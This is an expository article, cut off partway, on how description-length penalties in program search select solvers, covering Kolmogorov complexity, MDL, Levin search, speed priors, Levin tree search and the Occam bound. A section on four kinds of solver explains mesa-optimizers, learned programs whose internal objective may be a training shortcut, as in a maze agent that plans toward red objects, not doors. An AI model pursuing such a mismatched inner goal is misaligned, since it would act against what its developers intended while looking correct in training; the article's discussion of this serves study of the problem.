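# Description-length penalties in program search and the solvers they select

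## Description length and the kinds of solver at issue

Program search methods find computer programs automatically. Someone supplies a task, usually as a set of inputs with correct answers, and a procedure generates candidate programs, runs them, scores them and keeps the best. The candidates may be code in an ordinary programming language or neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Some procedures go through candidates in order of length, starting with the shortest. Genetic algorithms make random changes to a population of candidates and keep the ones that score well. Neural networks are usually trained by repeatedly adjusting all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

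For any finite set of examples, infinitely many programs answer every example correctly but differ on other inputs, so a score that counts only right answers cannot distinguish them. A description-length penalty is a term in the score that grows with the number of bits needed to write a program in an agreed code. When two programs do equally well on the examples, the search therefore returns the shorter one. The penalty is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, and people usually add it to stop a search from memorizing its examples. Whether it does so, and what it selects instead, depends on how one measures length and what one means by solving a task.

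### Codes and their lengths

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword, to each thing a sender might transmit. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives an example with three symbols: *a* gets the codeword 0, *b* gets 10 and *c* gets 11. This is a prefix-free code (or prefix code) because no codeword is the beginning of another. A receiver can therefore split a run of digits into codewords without separators between them. If *c* had the codeword 01 instead, the message 010 could mean *a* then *b*, or *c* then *a*.

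Short codewords are scarce. There are only two strings of length one and four of length two, and in a prefix-free code each short codeword also uses up every longer string that begins with it. Kraft's inequality makes this exact. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, then in any prefix-free code

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1,$$

and any set of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix-free code. In the three-symbol example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4, which is exactly 1. Probabilities also sum to 1, so lengths and probabilities translate into each other: a codeword of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(-L), and an outcome of probability P gets a codeword of -log₂ P bits, give or take rounding. Each extra bit of length halves the probability.

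Short descriptions are scarce, so no code can compress most sequences by much. For any code fixed in advance, at most a fraction 2^(-k) of sequences of a given length can shrink by more than k bits. If the data are tosses of a fair coin, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

A programming language is a code too, since a program describes whatever it prints. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly a print command followed by the whole sequence. The third has about four 0s for every 1 but no other pattern, and it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

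The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. For solvers, the relevant version is the complexity of a function f, written K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that returns f's output on every input. No general method can compute K. A method that tried programs in order of length would run into some that never halt, and no test can identify all of these beforehand. But the length of any program that prints x and halts is an upper limit on K(x), so a real search works with the shortest program it has found so far. K doesn't include running time, whereas Levin cost adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

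All these lengths depend on a reference language, the programming language or code in which one counts the bits. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for language B written in language A. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program for x in B gives a program for x in A. This program is longer than the original by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. The same construction works with A and B swapped.

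The theorem is more reassuring for large data than for small. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, switching languages hardly matters for a description of billions of bits, but it can easily reverse the order of two programs of 60 and 500 bits. Grünwald also warns that the theorem is of little use for small samples, where the hypothesis with the shortest description may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax.

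### The two-part code

K(x) measures the cost of reproducing data exactly. Most data that people want to learn from are partly regular and partly noise, and it helps to pay for the two separately. The statistician Jorma Rissanen proposed a way to do so in 1978 under the name minimum description length, or MDL. According to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Rissanen's original paper already contained the two-part code, which remains important in practice. In the notation of Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, the principle is to choose the hypothesis H that minimizes

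$$|H| + |D:H|.$$

The term |H| is the number of bits used to describe the hypothesis, which in program search is the candidate program. The term |D:H| is the number of bits used to describe the data D to someone who already has H. If H assigns probabilities to outcomes, |D:H| is the total surprise, which is the sum of -log₂ p over all the data, where p is the probability H assigned to the outcome that occurred. An outcome with probability 1 adds no bits, one with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 adds ten.

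For tasks that consist of inputs and answers, or labels, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe the code as a message between two people who both have the inputs. The sender transmits a hypothesis, then the labels encoded using that hypothesis. The inputs therefore add nothing to the message's length, and only the relation between inputs and labels counts toward it.

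Curve fitting shows the trade-off between the terms. A polynomial of degree at most n - 1 can pass exactly through any n points with different x-values, but its n coefficients take many bits to write. A straight line needs only two coefficients, but correcting its errors takes additional bits. The total is usually smallest for a fairly simple curve that fits well but not perfectly.

Measuring a neural network's description length requires a way to encode the network. Abudy and colleagues encode the number of units, the type of each, the connections between them, and every weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 has a short code because it equals 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 has a longer one because it equals 1,117/50,000. Standard penalties on the size of weights would instead penalize 0.1 more. They would also let a network, in principle, store an entire body of text in the digits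 of one small weight with little penalty. The second term, |D:H|, is the cross-entropy loss that engineers already minimize when they train networks to predict, so MDL amounts to ordinary training plus a length penalty.

There is also a reading of the sum in terms of probability. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after one has seen the data:

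$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log_2 P(H \mid D) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H) - \log_2 P(H) + \log_2 P(D).$$

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so it cannot affect the choice. Let the prior probability of each hypothesis, its probability before any data, be 2^(-|H|). By Kraft's inequality, these priors sum to at most 1. Then -log₂ P(H) is |H|, and -log₂ P(D | H) is |D:H|, so the hypothesis with the shortest two-part code is the one with the highest probability given the data. A program one bit longer must make the data at least twice as probable to do as well.

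This equivalence holds for any prefix-free code, and choosing the code means choosing the prior. Grünwald treats the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data. The strategy can work well even when the process behind the data is very complicated, so using it doesn't require believing that the world is simple. The most probable hypothesis does not always give the best prediction, because the best prediction can require averaging over several hypotheses, which a search that returns one program does not do. Vitányi and Li imagine a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, where the evidence favours 1/3 by two to one. The most probable hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3, but the best forecast averages over both hypotheses and gives 4/9.

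The prequential code also measures length, but without writing the model down. It predicts each item from the items before it and adds up the surprise at each item. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a receiver who runs the same training procedure on the labels decoded so far also ends up with the trained network, even though the sender never transmits its weights.

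### A worked example: parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data are the parities of 500 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings, and the receiver already has those 500 strings in order.

A lookup table needs one bit for each label, so it takes 500 bits, ignoring the few bits that announce a table. It gives the receiver every label, so |H| is 500 and |D:H| is 0. The total would be the same if we counted the table as no hypothesis and sent the 500 labels as raw data. Suppose a program that computes parity takes 60 bits in the reference language. It also gets every label right, so its total is 60 bits. This is 440 bits less than the table's total, which makes the parity program 2^440 times as probable as the table.

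With only 40 examples, the table takes 40 bits and the parity program still takes 60. The length penalty now favors the table by 20 bits, a factor of about a million. Both programs work as before and the labels are still parities, but the rule's fixed length is spread over fewer labels. The two programs are the same length at 60 examples. A length penalty therefore rules out memorization only when it takes more bits than the shortest rule.

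In this example, |D:H| is zero for both candidates because both fit the data perfectly. Suppose whoever collected the 500 strings accidentally picked only those whose first bit equals their parity, which is true of half of all 16-bit strings. A program that returns the first bit would then also fit every example. If it takes 20 bits, it beats the parity program by 40 bits, even though it gives the wrong answer on the other half of all 16-bit strings.

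If three of the 500 strings break the pattern, the sender can keep the first-bit program and list its mistakes, using about 9 bits to say how many there are and about 24 to say which. The total is about 53 bits, still less than 60. With five such strings, the total rises to about 67 bits, and the parity program has the shortest code again.

### Four kinds of solver

The parity example contains three of the candidates discussed below. One is a *lookup table*, a program that stores the answer to each training case. For any other input, it can only return a default or a guess.

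The first-bit program is a *shortcut*, a short rule that works on the training data because of a regularity that doesn't hold elsewhere. The term comes from research on neural networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) apply it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world ones. They point to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all kinds of learning systems, including animals.

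A *general solver* gives correct answers on cases of the task that were not used to select it. The parity program is one. A solver is always general over some range of cases. A parity program that steps through exactly 16 positions is general over 16-bit strings but useless on 20-bit strings, while one that steps through to the end of its input handles both. A description of a solver as general should therefore state which new cases count.

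The remaining kind of solver needs more vocabulary, most of which comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A program search or a training process is an optimizer in this sense, and its criterion for selecting programs is the *base objective*. Sometimes the program it selects also runs an *inner search*, generating and comparing candidate answers before it acts. If an objective represented inside the program scores those candidates, the program is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word used here to mean "below", as the counterpart of "meta") and the objective is its *mesa-objective*. The programmers choose only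 the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever the outer search found that produced good results in training.

These four kinds can overlap because their definitions concern different properties. "General solver" and "shortcut" describe how a program behaves on new cases, while "mesa-optimizer" describes how it is built. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

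They illustrate this with a bottle cap, an example from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because a designer mentally searched through possible shapes for one that would. The cap itself doesn't compare alternatives, so it is a product of optimization but not an optimizer. Likewise, a search selected the parity program, which is right on every 16-bit string, but the program itself only counts.

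A chess program that searches lists the legal moves, works out the possible replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. This inner search has an explicit objective and lets the program play well from positions that nobody has reached before, so the program is both an optimizer and a general solver. It would also be a mesa-optimizer if an outer search had found the whole program, including the tree search. In the leading programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, however, engineers wrote the search by hand and training supplied only the judgment of positions. Good play does not always require search, since a few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

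A program with an inner search can also rely on a shortcut. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. Training could produce a program that plans routes to doors or one that plans routes to red things, and the two behave identically in the training mazes. If someone then paints the doors blue and adds red objects, the second program still plans competently in the new mazes, but its routes lead to the red objects because its objective was a shortcut.

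Of the other three kinds of solver, only a lookup table cannot also be a mesa-optimizer, since a program that only retrieves stored answers never compares alternatives. For the other two, test scores on new cases are evidence about generality but don't establish whether the program searches internally. That requires examining what the program computes. Even then, the boundary is unclear. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one.

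There are three competing views about what a length penalty selects. The first is that it selects general solvers, because with enough varied examples the true rule has a shorter description than anything else that fits them. The second is that it selects shortcuts, because real data tend to contain some accidental regularity with a shorter description than the true rule. The third is that it selects mesa-optimizers on tasks that require complicated behaviour, because a search procedure and a goal may take fewer bits to write than the behaviour they produce.

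## Levin search and the price of running time

A search by length alone would have to run each program until it halted before trying the next, so it would get stuck on the first program that never halts. Running many programs side by side avoids this, and one of them will eventually produce a right answer. But a shorter program may still be running then, and there is no general way to tell whether it will produce a right answer too.

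A workable search therefore has to ration running time. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, starts from two algorithms for the same problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes, which takes twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, does the same with all programs. Because there are infinitely many programs, they cannot have equal shares of the time. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(-l), and if the programs form a prefix-free code, the shares sum to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality.

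### The schedule and its bound

Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* describes an implementation that works in phases, since no computer can run infinitely many programs in parallel. In phase k, the search runs every program of length l ≤ k from the beginning for up to 2^(k-l) steps and checks its output. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets up to 128 steps, an 8-bit program gets up to 4, and a 10-bit program gets 1. If an output is correct, the search stops. Otherwise it moves to phase k + 1, which doubles the step limit for each of these programs and gives programs of length k + 1 their first step.

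Levin cost, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time, comes straight out of this schedule. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give the derivation. A program of length l that needs t steps finishes in phase k exactly when

$$t \le 2^{k-l}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad l + \log_2 t \le k.$$

The search reaches programs in order of Levin cost, rounded up to a whole number, without requiring their running times in advance. Kt(x) is the smallest Levin cost of any program that prints x. Unlike K(x), it is computable, because once the search finds a program that prints x with Levin cost c, any program with a lower Levin cost must have fewer than c bits and finish in fewer than 2^c steps, which leaves a finite number of programs to check.

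The total time is also easy to bound. Suppose a solver has l bits and takes t steps. It finishes by the first phase k that is at least l + log₂ t, so 2^k is less than 2 · 2^l · t. Phase k itself takes at most 2^k steps, by Kraft's inequality again. The earlier phases repeat a lot of work, but each is half the size of the next, and 2 + 4 + ... + 2^k is less than 2 · 2^k. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

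$$4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t$$

steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gets 2 · 2^l · t from an argument credited to Solomonoff, in which the solver uses up exactly its allowance in the last phase. Rounding up to a whole phase accounts for the other factor of two.

This holds for every solver at once, including those that nobody has discovered. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the input, so if some 100-bit program can factor n-digit numbers in n³ steps, Levin search can factor them in time proportional to n³ without anyone knowing the program. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem ...*, based on a 2021 talk, Levin recalls that his teacher Andrey Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract and preferred another result, on converting search problems into one another. Levin hurried both results into print after getting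 into trouble with the Soviet authorities.

### The checker and the constant

The search can stop only when an output passes a check for correctness. Most programs either run forever or print something irrelevant, so every output must be checked, and the t in the bound includes the checking time. The factor 2^l multiplies this time too, so a slow checker slows the whole search. Levin search suits problems whose answers are hard to find and easy to verify, such as factoring a number, proving a theorem in a formal system or writing code that passes given tests.

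The checker also determines what counts as a solver. If the problem is to factor one particular number, a program that prints the factors will pass. If the search is for a solver that fits a set of examples, the checker tests only those examples, so lookup tables and shortcuts pass too. Under the bound, a general solver has an advantage over these programs only to the extent that it is shorter or faster.

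Asymptotic analysis ignores the factor 2^l, but in practice it makes Levin search impractical. Schaul and Schmidhuber suggest that, for some concrete problems, the fastest solver is unlikely to fit into 50 bits of a general-purpose language, which is about six characters of text. Even at 50 bits, the factor is about 10^15, so Levin search could need more than 35,000 years to find and run a solver that takes a millisecond.

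Levin points out that each unnecessary bit the language adds to a program doubles the search time, but doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Levin's evidence is that human brains evolved for life in the trees and can still prove Fermat's Last Theorem, presumably because they have an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing built in. Levin admits that this is only a feeling. It is hard to estimate the constants from this example, because evolution did a great deal of searching before humans did any mathematics.

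The usual remedy is to give useful programs shorter codes. Schaul and Schmidhuber tried this on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. They had two existing solvers. One was fast on formulas that had a solution but never halted on those that had none, and the other was slower but handled both kinds. Their language assigned one codeword to the slower solver and all the rest to the faster one with different random seeds. On 100 formulas, half of them unsatisfiable, the search was never more than three times slower than the better solver. But the language can express only runs of these two solvers, and Schaul and Schmidhuber consider the trade-off between generality and slowdown unavoidable.

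Experience can shorten codes too. Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a searcher could build new solutions from references to old ones, and Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reuses earlier programs in this way over a sequence of tasks. In Achille and Soatto's analysis (*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, 2025), the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from past data equals the algorithmic information that the data share with the solution, which is roughly the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. Thirty shared bits can make the search about a billion times faster. The logarithm also cannot exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the data, so data from a very simple process can speed up the search only a little.

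### A worked example

Take a toy language in which one step is one addition, subtraction or memory access. The task is to find the square root of a perfect square whose root has up to 16 binary digits, and there are three training cases. Suppose that three programs pass the check:

- A brute-force program of 12 bits tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, squaring each number until it gets the input. There are 2^16 candidates and each squaring takes 16 additions, so it can need 2^20 steps.
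- A direct rule of 24 bits works out the root one digit at a time, as in long division. It needs one subtraction per digit, or 2^4 steps.
- A lookup table of 60 bits consists of three 16-bit roots and 12 bits of instructions, and takes 2^2 steps.

A penalty on length alone would select brute force. The Levin costs are 12 + 20 = 32 for brute force, 24 + 4 = 28 for the direct rule and 60 + 2 = 62 for the table, so Levin search stops in phase 28 with the rule. In that phase, the brute-force program gets 2^16 steps, a sixteenth of what it needs. The whole search takes fewer than 2^29 (about 540 million) steps to find the rule, which runs in 16 steps.

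The rule and the brute-force program are both general solvers and give the same answers. Here the time penalty changes only how the selected program works, since brute force runs an inner search and the rule doesn't. Achille and Soatto prove more generally that, with no time penalty, a system that has a checker and unlimited time can get its answers by brute force without learning anything.

The outcome also depends on the size of the numbers. For roots of m digits, brute force takes m · 2^m steps and the rule takes m, so their Levin costs are 12 + m + log₂ m and 24 + log₂ m. Brute force has the lower Levin cost when m is below 12, and the rule does when m is above 12. A search run only on small cases can therefore select a program that is correct on all cases but far too slow on large ones.

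### Other ways to charge for computation

Levin cost penalizes running time only mildly. Doubling the running time adds one bit, so a program that is 20 bits shorter than another can take a million times as long and still have a Levin cost that is no higher. Other penalties weigh time against length differently, and the three square-root programs rank in a different order under each.

| Charge | Brute force | Direct rule | Lookup table | Cheapest |
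|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only: l | 12 | 24 | 60 | Brute force |
| Levin cost: l + log₂ t | 32 | 28 | 62 | Direct rule |
| Original speed prior: 2l + log₂ t | 44 | 52 | 122 | Brute force |
| Circuit size | about a million adders | 16 subtractors | at most 16 gates | Lookup table |

The speed prior is a probability distribution that gives low probability to outputs that take a long time to compute. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber starts from the postulate that the total probability of all outputs that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t. To sample from the resulting distribution, one tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes i tosses, allows a program 2^i steps. The program's bits also come from coin tosses, and the number of steps allowed is halved each time the program reads another bit. This procedure penalizes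 long programs twice, because each extra bit requires another coin toss to come out right and also halves the time allowed.

Filan and colleagues make this double charge explicit. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\,l(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x. They propose a variant, S_Kt, with 2^(-l) in place of 2^(-2l), so that each program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost. The difference matters in the example. Under the original prior, brute force has 2^8 = 256 times the weight of the direct rule, while under S_Kt the rule has 16 times the weight of brute force. A prior with "speed" in its name can thus prefer the slower program, because it charges even more for length than for time.

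Filan and colleagues also prove that a predictor using S_Kt makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence generated by a deterministic polynomial-time program. The original prior does equally well on such sequences. They have a guarantee for noisy sequences only with S_Kt. Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, which ignores running time. Neither is practical, because the paper's algorithm for the original takes exponential time and the one for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time.

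Circuit size penalizes computation much more heavily than Levin cost does. A circuit is a network of logic gates for inputs of one fixed length, and each gate operates once. A program can describe a million repetitions with a short loop, but a circuit that copies the program step by step needs separate gates for every repetition. Doubling the computation therefore roughly doubles the circuit's size, but adds only one bit to Levin cost. This rules out brute force in the example, but it doesn't favor the rule over the table. Two bits of the input are enough to tell the three known cases apart, and a single gate can compute any function of two bits, so the table needs at most one gate for each of its 16 output digits. With enough training cases, the table's circuit would become larger than the rule's.

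It is hard to determine how far circuit size and running time can diverge. According to Levin, Kolmogorov asked whether linear-size circuits could replace all polynomial-time algorithms, even slow ones. The question was still open at the time of the 2021 talk.

### Searching through proofs

Levin search has the factor 2^l in its running time because it keeps dividing its time among all programs until one succeeds. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids this factor by running a program at length only after finding a proof that it is correct. The user supplies a formal specification of the function, which can be a slow program that computes it. Three processes then share the computer. The first uses 10% of the time to list proofs in order of length. When a proof shows that a program matches the specification on every input and stays within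 some time bound, this process adds the program and its bound to a list. The second uses another 10% to compute the listed bounds for the given input. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the smallest bound found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches programs whenever one with a smaller bound is found.

For any program p with a provable time bound t_p, the total time on input x is at most

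$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to compute the bound itself. The factor of 5 replaces 2^l, and there is no need to check outputs, because the proof covers them. The cost has moved into the constants. The term c_p is proportional to 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits, so a proof of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters, adds a number of steps with over 300 digits. The factor d_p is exponential in the combined length of the program and its time bound. If no quickly computable bound exists, d_p multiplies the running time and the advantage over Levin search disappears.

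Some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of longer and faster ones. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by restricting its search to provable programs.

Hutter also concludes that the fastest program for a function is, in a sense, among the shortest that provably compute it. His algorithm consists of the specification plus a fixed amount of scheduling code, so it is hardly longer than the specification, yet on large inputs it comes within a factor of five of the fastest provable program. A short program therefore need not be slow on large enough inputs, but this one gets its speed by searching through proofs and other programs as it runs, and its constants make it impractical. The method also needs a specification that determines the right answer for every input, which a finite set of training examples doesn't provide. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help with poorly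 specified problems.

### Levin tree search

The phase schedule works for any probability distribution P over programs. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives the general form, in which a program p runs for up to 2^i · P(p) steps in phase i. Levin's version sets P(p) to 2^(-l). A learned distribution can do better, and the search can cover objects other than programs.

Levin tree search, or LTS, applies the idea to puzzles. Each node of the search tree is a position, each branch is an action, and a policy assigns a probability to every action at every node. The probability π(n) of a node is the product of the action probabilities along the path to it. LTS visits nodes in increasing order of d(n)/π(n), where d(n) is the node's depth. The logarithm of this ratio is log₂ d(n) - log₂ π(n). This has the same form as Levin cost, with the path's improbability in bits replacing program length and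 its depth replacing running time.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, prove that LTS reaches a solution n* after visiting at most

$$1 + \frac{d(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}$$

nodes. The proof resembles the one for Levin search. Consider the part of the tree that LTS has visited by then. The depth of each outermost node is its probability times its cost, and its cost is no more than that of the solution. The probabilities of the outermost nodes sum to at most 1, so their depths sum to at most d(n*)/π(n*). Apart from the root, every visited node lies on a path to one of them, so the sum of the depths counts it at least once.

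The bound depends heavily on the policy. If a solution is 20 moves deep and the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the bound is about 165 nodes. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over four moves, the bound is about 22 trillion. Because the bound is a formula in the policy's probabilities, training can minimize it directly. The program solves the puzzles it can within a budget, adjusts the policy to make those solutions more probable, and tries the rest again, with a larger budget if it gets stuck. LTS returns a sequence of moves for only one puzzle, so anything that carries over to other puzzles is in the policy.

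Orseau and colleagues used a policy that combines many simple predictors, each based on a small part of the position. On the 24-tile sliding puzzle, it solved every test case, visiting about 5,700 nodes on average, while an earlier neural network policy had solved fewer than 1%. On Rubik's cube, it needed 498 nodes on average, compared with around 600,000 for DeepCubeA, an earlier system. But DeepCubeA was looking for short solutions, and its solutions averaged 21.5 moves, compared with 81.7 for Orseau and colleagues' policy. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving with Bounded Language Model Queries* (2026) applies LTS to language models, treating steps of reasoning, or "thoughts", as the actions.

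Plain LTS makes poor use of signs of progress. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) imagine a binary tree 100 levels deep with one solution at the bottom. At level 50, 1,000 nodes are marked, and the solution lies below one of them. A search that finds the marked nodes and restarts from each visits at most about 1,001 · 2^51 nodes. LTS can need 2^99, hundreds of billions of times more. Their algorithm, root-LTS, in effect starts a separate LTS at every node and divides the effort according to weights from a component called a rerooter. If LTS takes time T, root-LTS with q well-placed restarts takes time proportional to q · T^(1/q) in the best case. The paper leaves open where good weights would come from.

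In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) propose rerooters for Levin tree search (LTS). One groups positions into clusters and gives more weight to clusters that the search has hardly explored, another uses a learned estimate of the distance to the goal, and a hybrid adds the two. On test problems from CraftWorld, a crafting game, the hybrid visited about 1,350 nodes on average and plain LTS about 306,000. In BoulderDash, where an agent collects diamonds to unlock an exit, plain LTS solved 10 of 100 problems, while the hybrid solved all of them and visited 93 nodes on average. The hybrid helped much less on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where it visited 1,736 nodes and plain LTS 1,914. Weighted A*, a standard method that uses no policy, needed only 1,201. Tuero and colleagues suspect that the gain was small because positions in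 Sokoban fall less neatly into clusters.

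## The case that short programs solve the problem in general

Levin search returns the program with the lowest combined penalty for length and running time among those that pass a check, which usually covers only a few cases. According to the first of the three views, that program will also be right on other cases if it is much shorter than the answers it reproduces.

Short programs are scarce, so one is very unlikely to reproduce a long list of answers by luck. If the 500 labels in the parity example had come from coin tosses, the chance that even one 60-bit program fitted all of them would be at most 2^(-440). If a search does find such a program, the labels almost certainly contain a pattern that the program uses. Abudy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks. Compression depends on finding real regularities, so penalizing a network's length discourages it from memorizing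 accidental patterns.

This shows that the labels seen so far follow a pattern, but not that the pattern continues. The Occam bound, a theorem from learning theory, covers the case where new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

### The Occam bound

Suppose someone draws n examples independently from a distribution, and a search returns a program of l bits that gets all of them right. The program's error is the probability that it is wrong on another example from the same distribution. If a program's error is above ε, its chance of getting all n examples right is below (1 - ε)^n, which is at most e^(-εn). There are at most 2^l programs of l bits, so the chance that any program this bad fits all the examples is below 2^l · e^(-εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

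$$\text{error} \le \frac{l \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least 1 - δ, this formula holds for every l-bit program that fits all the examples. If the programs form a prefix-free code, it also holds for all lengths at once, so l does not have to be chosen in advance. Each program gets a share δ · 2^(-l) of the permitted failure probability, and by Kraft's inequality these shares sum to at most δ.

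For the 60-bit parity program, with 500 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is (41.6 + 4.6)/500, or about 9.2%. With 5,000 examples it falls to 0.92%. The program's real error is zero, so the bound overestimates it. For the 500-bit lookup table, the bound with 500 examples is 70%, which is uninformative because random guessing has an error of only 50%.

The bound assumes that the examples are independent, that someone fixed the code before seeing them, and above all that the test cases come from the training distribution. The first-bit program shows how much the bound depends on this last assumption. The program has 20 bits, so the formula bounds its error at 3.7%, lower than for the parity program, yet it is wrong on half of all 16-bit strings. The bound still holds for the training distribution, because the 500 strings all came from the half it classifies correctly, and it makes no mistakes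 on further strings collected in the same way.

The bound also limits only the average error, so a program that fails on every string of more than 20 symbols can satisfy it if such strings are rare.

The derivation requires only that there are few programs, not that they are short. Any list of 2^60 programs fixed in advance has the same guarantee, even if each program is a million bits long. A preference for short programs therefore helps only if a list of short programs is more likely to include a correct one than other lists of the same size. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* answers a related objection, that most pairs of problems share nothing that a learner can exploit. It argues that this is true only if all problems are equally likely, and that the problems people work on are a small, untypical set with a great deal of structure. The evidence for the claim about structure has to come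 from experiments.

### Counting from three examples

*Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (Schmidhuber, 1995) and a longer version, *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (Schmidhuber, 1997), use a form of Levin search to find the weights of a very simple network. The network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their weighted sum. Its task is to count the 1s in the input, and the search uses only three examples.

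Only one set of weights is right for every input, the one in which all 100 weights equal 1. But three examples give only three equations for 100 unknowns, so infinitely many other sets also fit them. Ordinary gradient training does not favor the correct set, since it never changes a weight whose input was 0 in all three examples.

Schmidhuber searched over programs that write out a network's weights, rather than over the weights themselves, so that a network with many weights could still have a short description. Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated the experiment with the same 13 instructions and found the original solution, which is the four symbols 1, 0, 2, 0. Instruction 1 outputs the number stored at the address that follows it, and instruction 2 jumps to the address that follows it. Both addresses are 0, where the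 program's first symbol, a 1, is stored. The program outputs a 1, jumps back to the start, and repeats until it has set all 100 weights, which takes 201 steps. A second solution, 1, 1, 2, 0, copies the 1 from its second symbol instead. These were the only programs of up to four symbols that fitted the three examples, and both are right on every other input.

The Occam bound does not explain this striking result. cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, a more recent version of the experiment, searches directly for a program that counts. Its language has eight instructions of 3 bits each. After about 770,000 programs and one second on a laptop, the search finds a 15-bit program that starts from 0 and repeatedly reads the next input and adds it. The program is right on all 200 test inputs. But for 15 bits and three examples, the formula only limits the error to at most 500%, which guarantees nothing.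 The program also isn't much shorter than its data, since three numbers between 0 and 100 take only about 20 bits to list.

The result depended mostly on the language. One of cybertronai's eight instructions jumps back to the start of a loop if there are inputs left to read, which is what a counting program needs. Schmidhuber's papers have a second task, adding up the positions of the 1s, for which the correct weights are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. With another small language, cybertronai found a three-instruction program for this task after trying only 58 programs. The experiment shows that a length penalty finds the general rule when the language suits the task, which is a narrower claim than that short programs solve the problem in general. The claim is still narrower if, as a defender of the general view can reply, a sensible language should make common operations such as counting short.

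The 1997 paper claims success only on "toy problems" where the search is feasible. It leaves large-scale applications and learning from one task to the next for later work.

### Learning to solve the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver runs Levin search on a sequence of tasks, learning from one to the next. When it finds a program that solves the current task, it freezes the code, so later programs can run or copy it but cannot change it. For each new task, it divides its time equally between two searches. One tests the latest frozen program and extensions of it on the new task only. The other tries fresh programs, which must solve the new task and all the earlier ones.

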